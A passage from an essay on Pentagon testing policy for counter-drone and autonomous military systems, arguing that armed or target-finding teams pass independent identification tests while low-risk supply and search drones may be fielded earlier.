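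A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 applies this reasoning to defences against drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials can give temporary approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The services cannot repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Reusing results avoids pointless work when two services buy the same sensor. Reusing them for a team is riskier, because a vehicle tested with one service's vehicles may follow different conventions from those of another service.

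The case for independent testing before use is strongest when users can't see a failure coming or when the failure would harm other people. Suppose an armed team wrongly labels one in 1,000 friendly contacts as hostile and meets ten friendly contacts a day. The first error would come after about 100 days on average, by which time hundreds of units might have the same software. Until then, users' feedback would probably be excellent. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that rushing the new directive could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing. Companies and programme managers also have reasons to read ambiguous results favourably, and outside testers don't share those reasons.

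Independent testing does not guarantee that faults will be fixed, as the Patriot batteries' long-known identification problems show. Testing a system before use helps only if the testers can delay it when it fails, or at least restrict what it may do.

Early use seems right for supply drones and unarmed searches, where failures are visible and usually do little harm, as long as units report failures and engineers can withdraw a bad update. Armed teams should first have to pass independent tests, including tests with friendly vehicles, civilians and broken communication links. The Orchestrator competition's rounds show that testing in stages need not take years. The hardest cases are in between, such as an unarmed team that finds targets for someone else's weapons. A wrong label from such a team can also kill people, so the team should have to pass the same identification tests as an armed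 one.
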